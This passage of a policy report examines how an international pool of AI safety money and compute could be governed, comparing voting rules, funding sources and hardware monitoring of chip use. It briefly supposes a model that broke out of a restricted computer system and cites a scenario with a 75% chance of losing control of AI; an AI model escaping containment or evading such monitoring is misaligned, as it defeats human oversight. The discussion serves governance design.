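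Finally, Curl suggests that the organisation earn some of its own income. If laws required 45 leading AI companies to pay about $200,000 each for a yearly audit, the organisation would collect roughly $9 million a year, which he rounds to $10 million. That would help a small standards body, but it is at most 1% of his lowest estimate for joint research.

### Funds for access to AI

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund that would have an independent governing structure and could accept money and in-kind contributions from governments and companies. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for the fund. It is meant to help poorer countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power, not to support safety research.

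The target is in line with Curl's estimates for sharing the benefits of AI only if the fund spends the money quickly. Over five years it would provide $600 million a year, which is below his range. The Adaptation Fund's recent shortfalls also show that a target guarantees little when contributions are voluntary.

In-kind contributions could help close the gap but would again raise the question of who controls the hardware. If a company gave the fund $100 million of computing time in its own data centres, the fund's board could choose the users, but the company could still suspend their accounts. The company could also value its gift at list prices, which few large customers pay. A contribution agreement would need to specify the chips, the hours and the notice the company must give before withdrawing them.

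France has considered similar ideas. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, head of the 2025 Paris AI summit, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a world AI organisation that would set binding standards. A fixed percentage might be more dependable than pledges, as the Adaptation Fund's carbon levy was until credit prices collapsed.

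Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative with a more ambitious version of this purpose. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, with money from member states and development programmes. It could buy access to advanced AI or develop its own, then supply it at fair prices and adapt it to languages and needs that commercial developers neglect. They compare it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries.

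Cheap access may not be enough, because many intended users would also need reliable electricity, internet connections and training. Wide access also conflicts with safety, since a powerful general-purpose model can help criminals as well as hospitals. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to misuse its technology, or admit only those that accept common rules on AI.

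Such a condition would require the body distributing AI to judge its members' behaviour as well. A government that lost access could reasonably ask whether it had broken a rule or annoyed a large contributor. The fuel bank's fixed criteria help guard against this suspicion, but Ho and colleagues do not propose an equivalent procedure or a voting rule for the Collaborative.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

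China proposed a global AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which presented it as a response to developing countries' calls for better access to AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty.

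The 29 founders of a global AI co-operation body include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That made at least 37 signatories within about two weeks.

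Neither the United States nor any EU country is among the signatories named in these accounts. This limits what the organisation could offer a safety pool, because most companies developing the most advanced models outside China are American. It could still help its members agree on tests, or support countries that have no AI safety institute.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and will promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives much the same summary. Neither account describes the organisation's governing bodies, voting rule or budget, or says how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes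 effect.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, describes the organization's work in more detail. It lists making technical standards consistent, ensuring that AI products work together and supporting open-source software. It also includes wider access to AI as an aim, but mentions no fund or shared computing power.

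The RCC notice already calls the 29 signatories member states, but signing a treaty is often only the first step in joining it, and many governments then need their parliament's approval. Until the agreement's entry-into-force terms are known, the number of signatures measures diplomatic support but is a poor guide to how many countries will pay or take part in decisions.

If the organisation later acquired a safety fund, its members would have to decide whether the general council or a separate board would approve grants. Location would matter more if the organisation acquired chips. China would have custody of any machines in Shanghai regardless of the voting rule, and foreign developers would probably hesitate to send their models there. Many Chinese developers would have the same concern about machines in the United States.

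### Who would hold the six powers

The Shanghai organisation is missing from the table because the public accounts of its agreement do not assign any of these powers.

| Power | The US–China draft | The US-led allied project | The AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The Technical Body proposes changes; either Council member can veto them | The US government, after consulting participants | Not specified |
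| Choosing and removing board members | The United States and China hold the first seats and jointly appoint the Director-General | Allies have no explicit decision-making rights | Not specified |
| Determining income | Council members agree on the budget and their own shares | Governments and companies, before each new stage | Not specified |
| Approving allocations | American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs | The US government | Not specified |
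| Releasing the machine time | Data centre owners, under inspection | Operators of clusters in the United States | Not specified for machines; developers negotiate access to their models |
| Reversing decisions or replacing the board | Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions | Allies can object or leave | Not specified |

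## What each voting rule lets members pass or block

Because the funds described so far differ in size and membership, this section compares their voting rules by applying each one to the same invented fund. The invented fund has 20 members, all present and voting. Eight are contributors. A pays 36% of the money, B pays 20%, C pays 10%, and D through H pay 5% each. The other twelve are recipients, which pay 0.75% each, or 9% in total.

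The last column of the table gives a rough measure of how easily the fund can act. Twenty members can vote yes or no in 1,048,576 combinations, and the column shows the share of those combinations that would pass a proposal.

| Rule | What a proposal needs | Smallest groups that can block | Share of possible votes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of members and 60% of contributions (GEF) | 12 members who pay at least 60% | A and any other contributor; A and six recipients; any nine members | 15% |
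| Two-thirds, with a majority of each group (Multilateral Fund) | 14 members, including five contributors and seven recipients | Four contributors; six recipients; any seven members | 5% |
| Two-thirds (Adaptation Fund) | 14 members | Any seven members | 6% |
| Four-fifths (loss and damage fund) | 16 members | Any five members | 0.6% |
| Four-fifths, with fewer than four opponents from either group (Green Climate Fund) | 16 members | Four contributors; four recipients; any five members | 0.5% |
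| Consensus, or a veto for every member | No objections | Any one member | About one in a million |

A can't block a proposal alone under the GEF's rule, because opponents need more than 40% of contributions and A pays 36%. But if A opposes a proposal, the other 19 members account for only 64% of contributions, so any other contributor can defeat it by joining A. Without A, at least five members must oppose a proposal to block it on contributions.

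The size of a payment makes no difference under the other rules. A, B and C pay 66% of the money, yet under any of the next four rules they would lose if everyone else voted against them. With a plain two-thirds majority, the twelve recipients and two of the 5% contributors could pass a budget while paying only 19% of it. The Multilateral Fund's rule raises the minimum share that a winning group must pay to about 32%, because at least five contributors have to agree.

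If contributors and recipients always voted as two blocs, all six rules would give the same result, because neither bloc could pass anything without the other. The choice of rule matters when a bloc splits, so contributors who expect to disagree among themselves should care more about it than those who expect to stay united.

### Absences, abstentions and delays

Existing funds differ in which members they count. A GEF proposal needs the support of 60% of all participating states, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. An Adaptation Fund proposal needs two-thirds of the members present, so an abstention counts against it but an absence doesn't. The loss and damage fund and the Green Climate Fund count members "present and voting", which normally excludes those who abstain. If four of the 20 members abstain under the plain four-fifths rule, 13 of the remaining 16 votes are enough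 to pass a proposal, and the smallest blocking coalition falls from five members to four.

Members can also block decisions by staying away. The GEF's Council needs two-thirds of its members present to do business. In the invented fund that would be 14, so seven absentees could stop a meeting, although it takes nine members to defeat a proposal by number of votes. Under the Adaptation Fund's rule, which requires only a simple majority present, ten would have to stay away.

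Under the GEF rules reprinted in 2024, when a Council member requires a formal vote, the written motion goes to all members and the vote waits until the next meeting. Regular meetings are in June and December, so the delay is usually six months. The Green Climate Fund's rule could prevent a vote entirely, because four-fifths must first agree that talks are exhausted, and five members of the hypothetical fund could withhold that agreement.

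### Voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose A, B and C set up a small side fund where votes are proportional to contributions and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes. They have 36, 20 and 10 votes, so a proposal needs 44 of the 66 to pass. A and B can pass one with 56 votes, as can A and C with 46, but B and C have only 30. B contributes twice as much as C, but they have equal influence because A needs the support of only one of them, and either is enough.

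The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if a particular member left:

- In the coalition of A and B, both are decisive.
- In the coalition of A and C, both are decisive.
- In the coalition of all three, only A is decisive, because either of the others could leave and the proposal would still pass.

A is decisive three times, B once and C once. Dividing by the total of five gives A 60% of the power and the others 20% each. The Shapley-Shubik index instead considers every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time, and counts how often each member's arrival makes the coalition win. There are six possible orders. A is decisive in four of them, B in one (A, B, C) and C in one (A, C, B), which gives A about 67% of the power and the others about 17% each. Both indices give B the same power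 as C, even though B contributes more money.

The same Banzhaf calculation for the full 20-member fund gives these shares of voting power:

| Member | Share of contributions | GEF's rule | Multilateral Fund's rule | Plain two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 16.3% | 5.5% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5% |
| D to H, each | 5% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Each recipient | 0.75% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 5% |
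| All recipients | 9% | 48% | 56% | 60% |

Even under the GEF's rule, which contributors prefer, A's share of voting power is less than half its share of payments. B again has little more power than C, although it pays twice as much. Under the Multilateral Fund's rule, a contributor has slightly more power than a recipient because one vote decides the majority more often among eight contributors than among twelve recipients.

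The index behind these figures treats every combination of votes as equally likely, including one in which A sides with eleven recipients against all the other contributors. Diplomats vote with their allies, and a large contributor that loses a vote can pay less next time, which no index measures. The figures are useful for finding a rule's hidden effects, such as B's wasted money, but they don't predict which members will get the decisions they want.

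Calculations for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes depend mostly on members' financial quotas, show a similar gap. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002), the economist Dennis Leech used figures from 1999, when the United States had about 17% of the votes. He found that it had considerably more than 17% of the power over ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority. The most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. But Leech also found that the 85% threshold gives the United States little power beyond this veto, because it needs so many other members to agree before it can pass anything.

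### Why votes matter when nobody calls one

A voting rule can affect negotiations even in a fund that almost never votes, because members can work out who would win. Suppose 17 members of the invented fund support a $10 million grant, and B, C and D want to cut it to $6 million. Under a two-thirds or four-fifths rule, the three know they would lose a vote, so they will probably accept a smaller concession, such as an extra audit. If every member had a veto, each of the three could hold out for the full cut. Under the plain four-fifths rule, they could do so together if two more members joined them.

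The evidence that threatening a vote can bring members to agreement is mostly anecdotal, since a threat that works leaves no vote to study. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) gives an example from May 2012, when governments could not agree on who should chair the group that later negotiated the Paris Agreement. The South African ambassador running the talks threatened to put the choice to a vote, which the rules allow for elections. The governments then agreed to appoint co-chairs. The ozone treaty's parties also settled a disputed committee election in 2026 when they faced their first vote.

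The threat of a vote is weaker if members have no practice in voting. In June 2013, delegations at another climate meeting argued at length over an agenda item, a Russian proposal to discuss how the climate talks make decisions. The chair asked for a show of hands on whether to let the argument continue. Many delegations abstained, and Depledge thinks they probably just didn't know what to do.

Calling a vote can also be risky for a side that is sure to win. Under the Multilateral Fund's rule, the other members of the invented fund could outvote A, B and C on a budget, but the fund could then lose much of its income if those three gave less at the next replenishment. The majority therefore has good reason to keep negotiating even after it has enough votes, so a rule that ignores contributions can still produce decisions that large contributors can accept.

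### What happens when there is no decision

A consensus rule gives every member a veto, which favours those who prefer inaction, because a fund usually spends nothing without a decision. If 19 members want to approve a grant and one objects, the 19 can't force it through. Climate Home News reports that in 2017, before the Green Climate Fund had a voting rule, the United Kingdom refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay.

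The advantage reverses once a programme is running. If 19 members want to close it early and one wants it to continue, it continues. What happens when members don't agree therefore matters as much as the number of votes required, and negotiators can choose it. For example, they could let last year's budget continue until members agree on a new one, or give every programme an end date after which it needs new approval.

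They could also let recommendations from staff or outside experts stand unless the board rejects them. Any group large enough to block a grant could then save one. In the invented fund, if a recommended grant stood unless 14 members voted against it, any seven supporters could protect it. If rejection took 16 votes, five supporters would be enough, and if it took all 20, one would be enough.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses that last version, called reverse consensus, for trade disputes. Under the system used before 1995, a panel's ruling needed consensus to take effect, so the government that lost could block it. Now the ruling takes effect unless the members reject it by consensus. That consensus would have to include the winning government, so adoption is close to automatic unless one side appeals.

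WTO members still choose appeal judges by ordinary consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States blocked new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear appeals. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. A fund with automatic approvals would have the same weakness if one member could block the appointment of its reviewers.

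Full reverse consensus would also suit a fund poorly, because any member whose project had a favourable recommendation could save it alone, even if the other 19 thought it was a waste of money. In practice the staff who wrote the recommendations would decide almost everything. Trade rulings carry less of this risk because they don't draw on a common budget.

The GEF has a milder procedure for decisions that can't wait for a meeting. Its chief executive sends members a proposal and gives them at least two weeks to respond. The proposal passes unless a member objects, though if it involves money, at least two-thirds of members (22 of the council's 32) must also reply. A single objection moves the matter to the next meeting, so a determined member has about as much power to delay as before, but a busy or indifferent member can't hold up a decision just by not replying.

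### When the treaty body can't vote

A treaty body that can act only by consensus may be unable to direct a board, even if the board itself has a good voting rule. The climate conference has been limited to consensus since its first session in 1995, when the UNFCCC recorded that the conference was applying its draft rules of procedure except for rule 42, on voting. It has done the same every year since.

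Rule 42 would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Grist reports that most UN bodies and several other environmental treaties allow votes in at least some circumstances. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed the rule, with advice from American lobbyists linked to fossil fuel companies. Depledge writes that the lobbyists passed notes to delegates during meetings until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

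Donors also helped keep the rule out. Negotiators had nearly agreed that financial decisions would need a majority of both donor and recipient countries, much as in the ozone treaty, but the United States and some European countries insisted on consensus. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters vote for all decisions, including financial ones. Developing countries liked this idea, but it had no chance because donors would always have lost such votes. The convention requires governments to adopt the rules by consensus, so each side could block the version it disliked.

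The November 2026 conference in Antalya showed the consequences for a fund. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the parties failed to agree on the GEF's report or on new guidance for the GEF. Their article is for Third World Network, which takes a side on who was to blame, but whether the parties adopted guidance is a simpler factual question. Under the schedule the parties chose in 2024, the next regular guidance is due in 2028. Unless they add some in 2027, the GEF will work for three years from guidance they wrote in 2025.

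If the treaty body can't agree on new guidance, the GEF's Council can keep approving grants under the old guidance, so the lack of agreement leaves the Council freer. Suppose the invented fund's 20 members also make up its treaty body, which works by consensus, while its board decides by a two-thirds vote. If the board starts funding something that 19 members come to dislike, the remaining member can stop the treaty body from ordering a change. It would then make little difference whether the treaty put the board under the treaty body's "authority" or only its "guidance".

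A single objector may not be able to stop the climate conference, because the climate treaty doesn't define consensus. Six countries prevented the conference from adopting the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. A year later in Cancún, the president of the talks overruled Bolivia, saying that consensus "does not mean unanimity". In Doha in 2012, the chair ignored Russia's request to speak and declared the text adopted. *Unanimity or standing aside*, a 2023 paper on the climate talks, describes a gentler practice, in which the chair asks countries that can live with a proposal to stand aside. The power to block therefore depends largely on who is objecting and whether the chair is willing to overrule them. A small state has more reason to fear being overruled than a large contributor does.

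The conference has still been able to make decisions by consensus. In Antalya the parties adopted 46, including the one that moved the Adaptation Fund to the Paris Agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that they could not agree on the two texts meant to set the conference's overall political direction, so those texts have no standing. When the parties needed a vote in 1995 to choose the site of the treaty's secretariat, they held rounds of secret ballots, which they called an "informal confidential survey". Montevideo, Toronto and Geneva dropped out in turn, leaving Bonn.

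The parties could legally get around the problem by amending the convention, which takes a three-quarters vote. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to add a voting rule. But each government would have to ratify the change, and those that didn't might not be bound by it. The proposal never won enough support, and the parties set it aside again in November 2026 (Goodfellow 2026, *The COP we need*).

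During the failed talks in Antalya, Panama called for replacing consensus with a simple majority, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. In the invented fund, a simple majority would let the twelve recipients pass anything without a single contributor's vote, so contributors would be very unlikely to accept it for financial decisions. An opinion article, Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, suggests either a seven-eighths vote or a majority of both developed and developing countries. Seven-eighths would mean 18 of the fund's 20 votes, which is still a high bar, but blocking a decision would take three members instead of one.

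Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, defended consensus by pointing to the Paris Agreement, though he also wants outside advice on possible reforms. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations in Antalya, said reform is difficult because "you also need consensus to change consensus". Governments writing a new treaty can avoid this problem by putting the voting rule in the treaty, before any party has a veto to protect.

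## A council and board for AI safety money and compute, worked through

This example reuses the fund from the voting comparison as an AI safety pool. Its 20 members contribute $500 million a year and 10,000 AI chips. They split the cost as before, so A, the largest contributor, pays 36%, or $180 million a year. A also hosts 4,000 of the chips, and B and C host 3,000 each. The members, amounts, dates and treaty clauses in this example are all hypothetical.

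Chips fail and data centres need maintenance, so suppose each chip is available 85% of the time. The pool then has 10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.85, or about 74.5 million chip-hours a year. The money pays for researchers, electricity and staff.

An existing organisation houses the pool. Its general council represents 60 governments, including the 20 parties to the AI treaty. The treaty body meets every November. The allocation board has ten members, five nominated by contributors and five by recipients. The treaty body and the board both try to reach consensus. If they can't, they vote under the Multilateral Fund's rule, which on the board requires seven votes, including at least three from each group.

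### Dividing the six powers

| Power | Holder | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The treaty body; the board writes the scoring guide | Every member is exposed to the risks | It meets once a year, and few delegates know the research |
| Choosing and removing board members | Each group nominates; the treaty body elects and can remove | The board answers to the parties | Groups may disagree about who belongs to them |
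| Determining income | The treaty body, every three years, on an agreed scale | The board can plan ahead | Contributors can refuse a larger total or fail to pay |
| Approving allocations | The board; staff approve small awards | Ten people can compare proposals | Staff and reviewers gain influence that nobody voted on |
| Releasing money or machine time | The council's organisation, through the trustee and hosts, on the board's instruction | It can sign contracts and sue | A reluctant council or host can stall |
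| Reversing decisions or replacing the board | The treaty body can change the rules or the board; the board can end a project that breaks its terms | Researchers can rely on their grants | The treaty body can't stop a bad project quickly |

The council has only the fifth power, and no discretion in using it. Its staff must pass on the board's instructions within ten days unless they suspect fraud. Of the council's 60 governments, 40 pay nothing into the pool and have made no promises under the AI treaty. That weighs against giving the council more power, even though it meets more often than the treaty body and already supervises the accounts.

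The treaty body's main power is also narrow. Every year it sets the percentages that go to open research, model testing and an emergency reserve, and it can declare kinds of work ineligible. If it could also send the board dozens of priorities, as the biodiversity conference did with the GEF, the board would end up choosing among them.

A would probably prefer the GEF's voting rule, under which it could block a decision with the help of any other contributor. The Multilateral Fund's rule protects the recipients and the smaller contributors better, but it gives A less reason to stay.

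### Where the chips would come from

A government that promises 4,000 chips may have to get them from companies that already use them. Those companies divide their chips among serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes models more powerful. They disclose little about the split.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the few figures on the share of compute that goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so a looser definition of safety work would give a higher share. If another 10% of research compute went to such work, a company could report either 6% or 16%.

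One week is a small sample, and outsiders have few ways to check it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Counting published papers is a poor substitute. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a forum post that used public data, pointed out that laboratories rarely publish the research that improves their best models.

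OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than humans (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

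Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the amount would soon have looked small. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is little more than 1% of what it has four years later. The pool's 10,000 chips have the same weakness. A treaty could instead set each contribution as a percentage of the contributor's current computing power.

Some researchers want governments to set minimum shares of compute by law. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for capability research. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

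Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit safety groups. If governments let them donate to a treaty pool too, the pool would have a source of compute that didn't depend on yearly budgets. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers monitoring and outside audits, but Gan notes that it sets aside no compute for safety research.

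The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, prefers a conditional rule. Companies would have incentives to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing AI, but only after automated AI research passed a risk threshold. This costs less if the danger never appears, but a pool that depended on it would have no chips until the threshold was passed, and then little time to learn how to use them.

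### Customers or capability research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models whether a company should take chips for safety research from capability research or from serving customers. The company in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The 5% may be high, since it equals about 9% of research compute, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported.

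The scenario begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present them as estimates. The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that safety research reduces all later risk, and that the danger ends after the 18 months.

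Taking chips from customers doesn't change the timetable for new capabilities, but taking them from capability research delays it. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. It also exposes people to the risks of each level for longer, and makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that researchers will no longer need at the end of the timetable.

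In the model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so halving the research share reduces speed by 29%. Because the company keeps adding chips, it finishes only 4.1 months late.

Gan then caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get during the 18 months. If all the compute for extra safety work comes from customers, their share falls from 45% to about 35%. They lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value, because the value of services in the model also grows with the square root of compute. The safety share rises to nearly 15%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

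The company can reduce the chance of catastrophe to 51% by doing more of the safety work early, while customers give up the same amount. Early findings protect against more of the later risk, and safety work takes less from customers while the company has fewer chips and weaker models. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

The main result is that the best source of safety compute depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use at the end. If that share is above 63.5%, finishing sooner is worth a lot to customers, and it is better to take safety compute from them than from capability research. If the share is lower, some should come from capability research too.

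That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company starts with more than 64% of its compute in research, capability research should contribute no matter how many chips customers could use. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be under 64%. Other reasonable ways of valuing customer services put the threshold anywhere from about 37% to 240%, and a threshold above 100% means capability research should always contribute.

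The model has only one company, whose rival can't react, and a regulator who can see and enforce every use of a chip. It is useful for working out what the choice depends on, but a poor basis for setting a number in a treaty. It does show a gap in the illustration, because A could supply all 4,000 chips from customers' share and continue its capability research at full speed. If the other members wanted to slow that research, the treaty would have to say where the chips must come from.

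### One year of the pool

In November, the treaty body sets the shares for the coming year:

| Purpose | Share | Money | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | 50% | $250 million | 37.2 million |
| Model testing | 35% | $175 million | 26.1 million |
| Emergency reserve | 15% | $75 million | 11.2 million |

The board calls for research proposals in December, outside experts score them in February, and the board ranks them in March. The previous year's projects use the chips until then. Each month of delay after March could leave up to 3.1 million chip-hours unused.

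A ranking is harder to apply when projects need both money and computing time. Suppose the 60 best proposals use all $250 million but only 25 million chip-hours. The remaining 12.2 million chip-hours would keep about 1,600 chips busy for a year, and the board can't save them for later. It therefore offers them to researchers who already have salaries and need only computing time. Some of these researchers' projects rank below others that the board rejected for lack of money, and the rejected applicants will complain.

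The testing share works differently, because the board can't rank models that nobody has built yet. It signs yearly contracts with several testing teams and agrees on terms with developers in advance. The staff can also approve small research awards throughout the year, up to a fixed total.

In April, the board sends its decisions to the council's organisation, which instructs the trustee and the hosts. The trustee pays the first instalments, and the hosts open accounts on their machines. The secretariat compares the hours researchers receive with the hours hosts promised. If availability falls by one percentage point across the pool, researchers lose 876,000 chip-hours a year.

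Leaving the reserve's 1,500 chips idle would be wasteful, so researchers can use them for work that the staff may interrupt. In an emergency, the staff stop those jobs and provide about 30,600 chip-hours a day. A test that needs 200,000 chip-hours would take about six and a half days.

### The largest contributor leaves

Suppose A withdraws after a dispute. The pool loses 36% of its money and A's 4,000 chips, leaving $320 million a year and about 44.7 million chip-hours. The reserve shrinks to 900 chips, so the same emergency test now takes about 11 days. B's share of the income rises from 20% to 31%, so the remaining members now depend heavily on B.

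If the board has already committed $400 million of next year's income to multi-year projects, its immediate problem is an $80 million shortfall.

A useful clause would require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and to keep paying and hosting during that time. It would make some governments hesitate to join, and the remaining members might not be able to enforce it, since Curl's penalty of suspending access works badly against a host. The United States owed the Green Climate Fund $2 billion for years and kept its seat.

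The treaty should therefore also limit the board's commitments for future years to what the pool would have without its largest contributor. Here the limit is $320 million, and the other $180 million goes to projects the board can finish paying for within the year. This clause requires nothing from A. The drawback is that over a third of the budget can't support long projects, even if A never leaves, and some of the best safety research may take several years.

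A third clause could stop any member from hosting more than a quarter of the chips. If A then left, 7,500 chips and about 55.8 million chip-hours would remain. But the largest cluster would shrink from 4,000 chips to 2,500, and developers would have to trust more hosts.

### A member objects that a project advances capabilities

Suppose the board funds a team that trains models to find and correct their own mistakes. A recipient country complains that the pool is helping AI companies build more powerful systems. The complaint has some merit, because a model that catches its mistakes is safer to use but can also finish longer and harder tasks, and companies can charge more for it.

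The AI Futures Project expects most safety research to be a mixture of this kind. In one forecast, the group assumes that when a company spends 25% of its compute on safety, that work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% directly on them would. The company doing the research also knows far more than a regulator about how it is likely to be used.

Its main remedy is to have companies publish the results of all work done with the required safety compute, and nearly all the code. Companies would then have little reason to use this compute to improve their products, because they would pay the full cost and share the benefits with their competitors.

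That incentive is weaker in a treaty pool, because the members, not the company, pay for the chips. Publication still stops a company from keeping the benefits to itself, but it also spreads any capability advance to everyone, which was the recipient country's worry. Companies may also keep their best code out of a project that has to publish, leaving the team to study less important models.

The treaty could let any member ask an independent panel to review a project. The panel would have 30 days to estimate how much the work advances AI capabilities and how much it reduces risk, and could recommend changing the project or ending its funding. The board would then decide. The project would continue during the review unless three board members asked for a pause.

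This is better than arguing over whether a project is "really" safety research, since it will often be both. But a member could use reviews to delay a competitor's work, and three board members could make a team lose a month of computing time. The panel would also need people who understand the research and don't work for a company with a stake in the outcome, and there aren't many of them.

Misclassifying research can matter more than misjudging how productive it is. Gan tests fixed rules that a regulator chooses before knowing how safety research works. These rules leave the risk at most 0.15 percentage points above the best choice among the rules tested when safety work doesn't advance capabilities, but up to 5.9 points above it when safety work does. The larger gap arises mainly because an informed regulator would have known that more safety work was feasible.

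### What records of chip use can show

The review panel will want to know what the team did with its chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict chip use, some of which work now. For example, data centres already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity. These records could confirm that a project used 400,000 chip-hours, if the host keeps them honestly.

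Software can also analyse patterns of use to identify AI training. It has been right about 95% of the time in cooperative settings, though nobody has tested it systematically against people trying to hide their work. Even at 95% accuracy, many flags can still be false. Suppose the pool runs 1,000 jobs that should not involve training, and 50 of them secretly do. If the software makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of job, it flags about 48 of the 50, along with about 48 jobs that involve no training. A flag would therefore be a good reason to ask questions, but weak evidence of cheating.

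Electricity use is a cruder signal. It can reveal a large undeclared data centre but can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method raises false alarms.

The tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own calculations, but the host could alter the counters through the chips' control software. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and widespread adoption would take an estimated four years more. Ansari thinks the meters should be designed to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

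Until then, people have to do much of the checking. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips and uses interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its limits on research. The AI Futures Project wants auditors inside companies. It thinks they would be enough for rules within one country but expects international agreements to need stronger hardware checks, because a government can tamper with machines on its own territory.

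The treaty could require each host to send usage records to the secretariat continuously and admit inspectors from at least two other members. Inspectors might learn commercial secrets, so some companies would refuse to take part. The records still wouldn't settle the complaint about the self-correcting model. They can show that a team trained something on 500 chips for a month, but someone has to read the code and test the model to judge its purpose.

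### A test that cannot wait for November

Suppose a testing team learns in March that a company will release a model in 12 days and that an early version broke out of a restricted computer system, but the treaty body won't meet for another eight months. Meetings this infrequent are likely to become a bigger problem because AI development is speeding up. In November 2026 an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

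The treaty could let the pool's director start an urgent test at the request of two members, one from each group. The director could use the emergency reserve for up to 14 days, and the board would have to approve anything longer. The board could also stop the test earlier by its ordinary vote. Without that vote the test would continue, so a government couldn't end it alone to protect its own company.

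The main drawback is that the director and any two members willing to cooperate could interrupt other researchers' work for a weak reason, or test a foreign company's model mainly to embarrass it. The director should therefore publish the reasons afterwards, and the treaty should limit how much of the reserve one emergency can use. A limit of a quarter would allow 2.8 million chip-hours, 14 times what this test needs.

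None of this helps if the company refuses to supply the model. Developers would need to agree in advance to provide it within, say, 48 hours, perhaps as a condition of using the pool themselves. A company that doesn't need the pool's chips could still decline.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving testers much more authority, through a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes audits the largest models and can pause their development if the risks are unacceptable. That would deal with the refusal, but governments would be much slower to sign such a treaty than to join a pool that only tests models, because the treaty would let foreign officials stop their companies' work. If the pool's test found a serious danger in those 12 days, the company's own government would have to decide whether to stop the release.

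### A member objects to sharing the results

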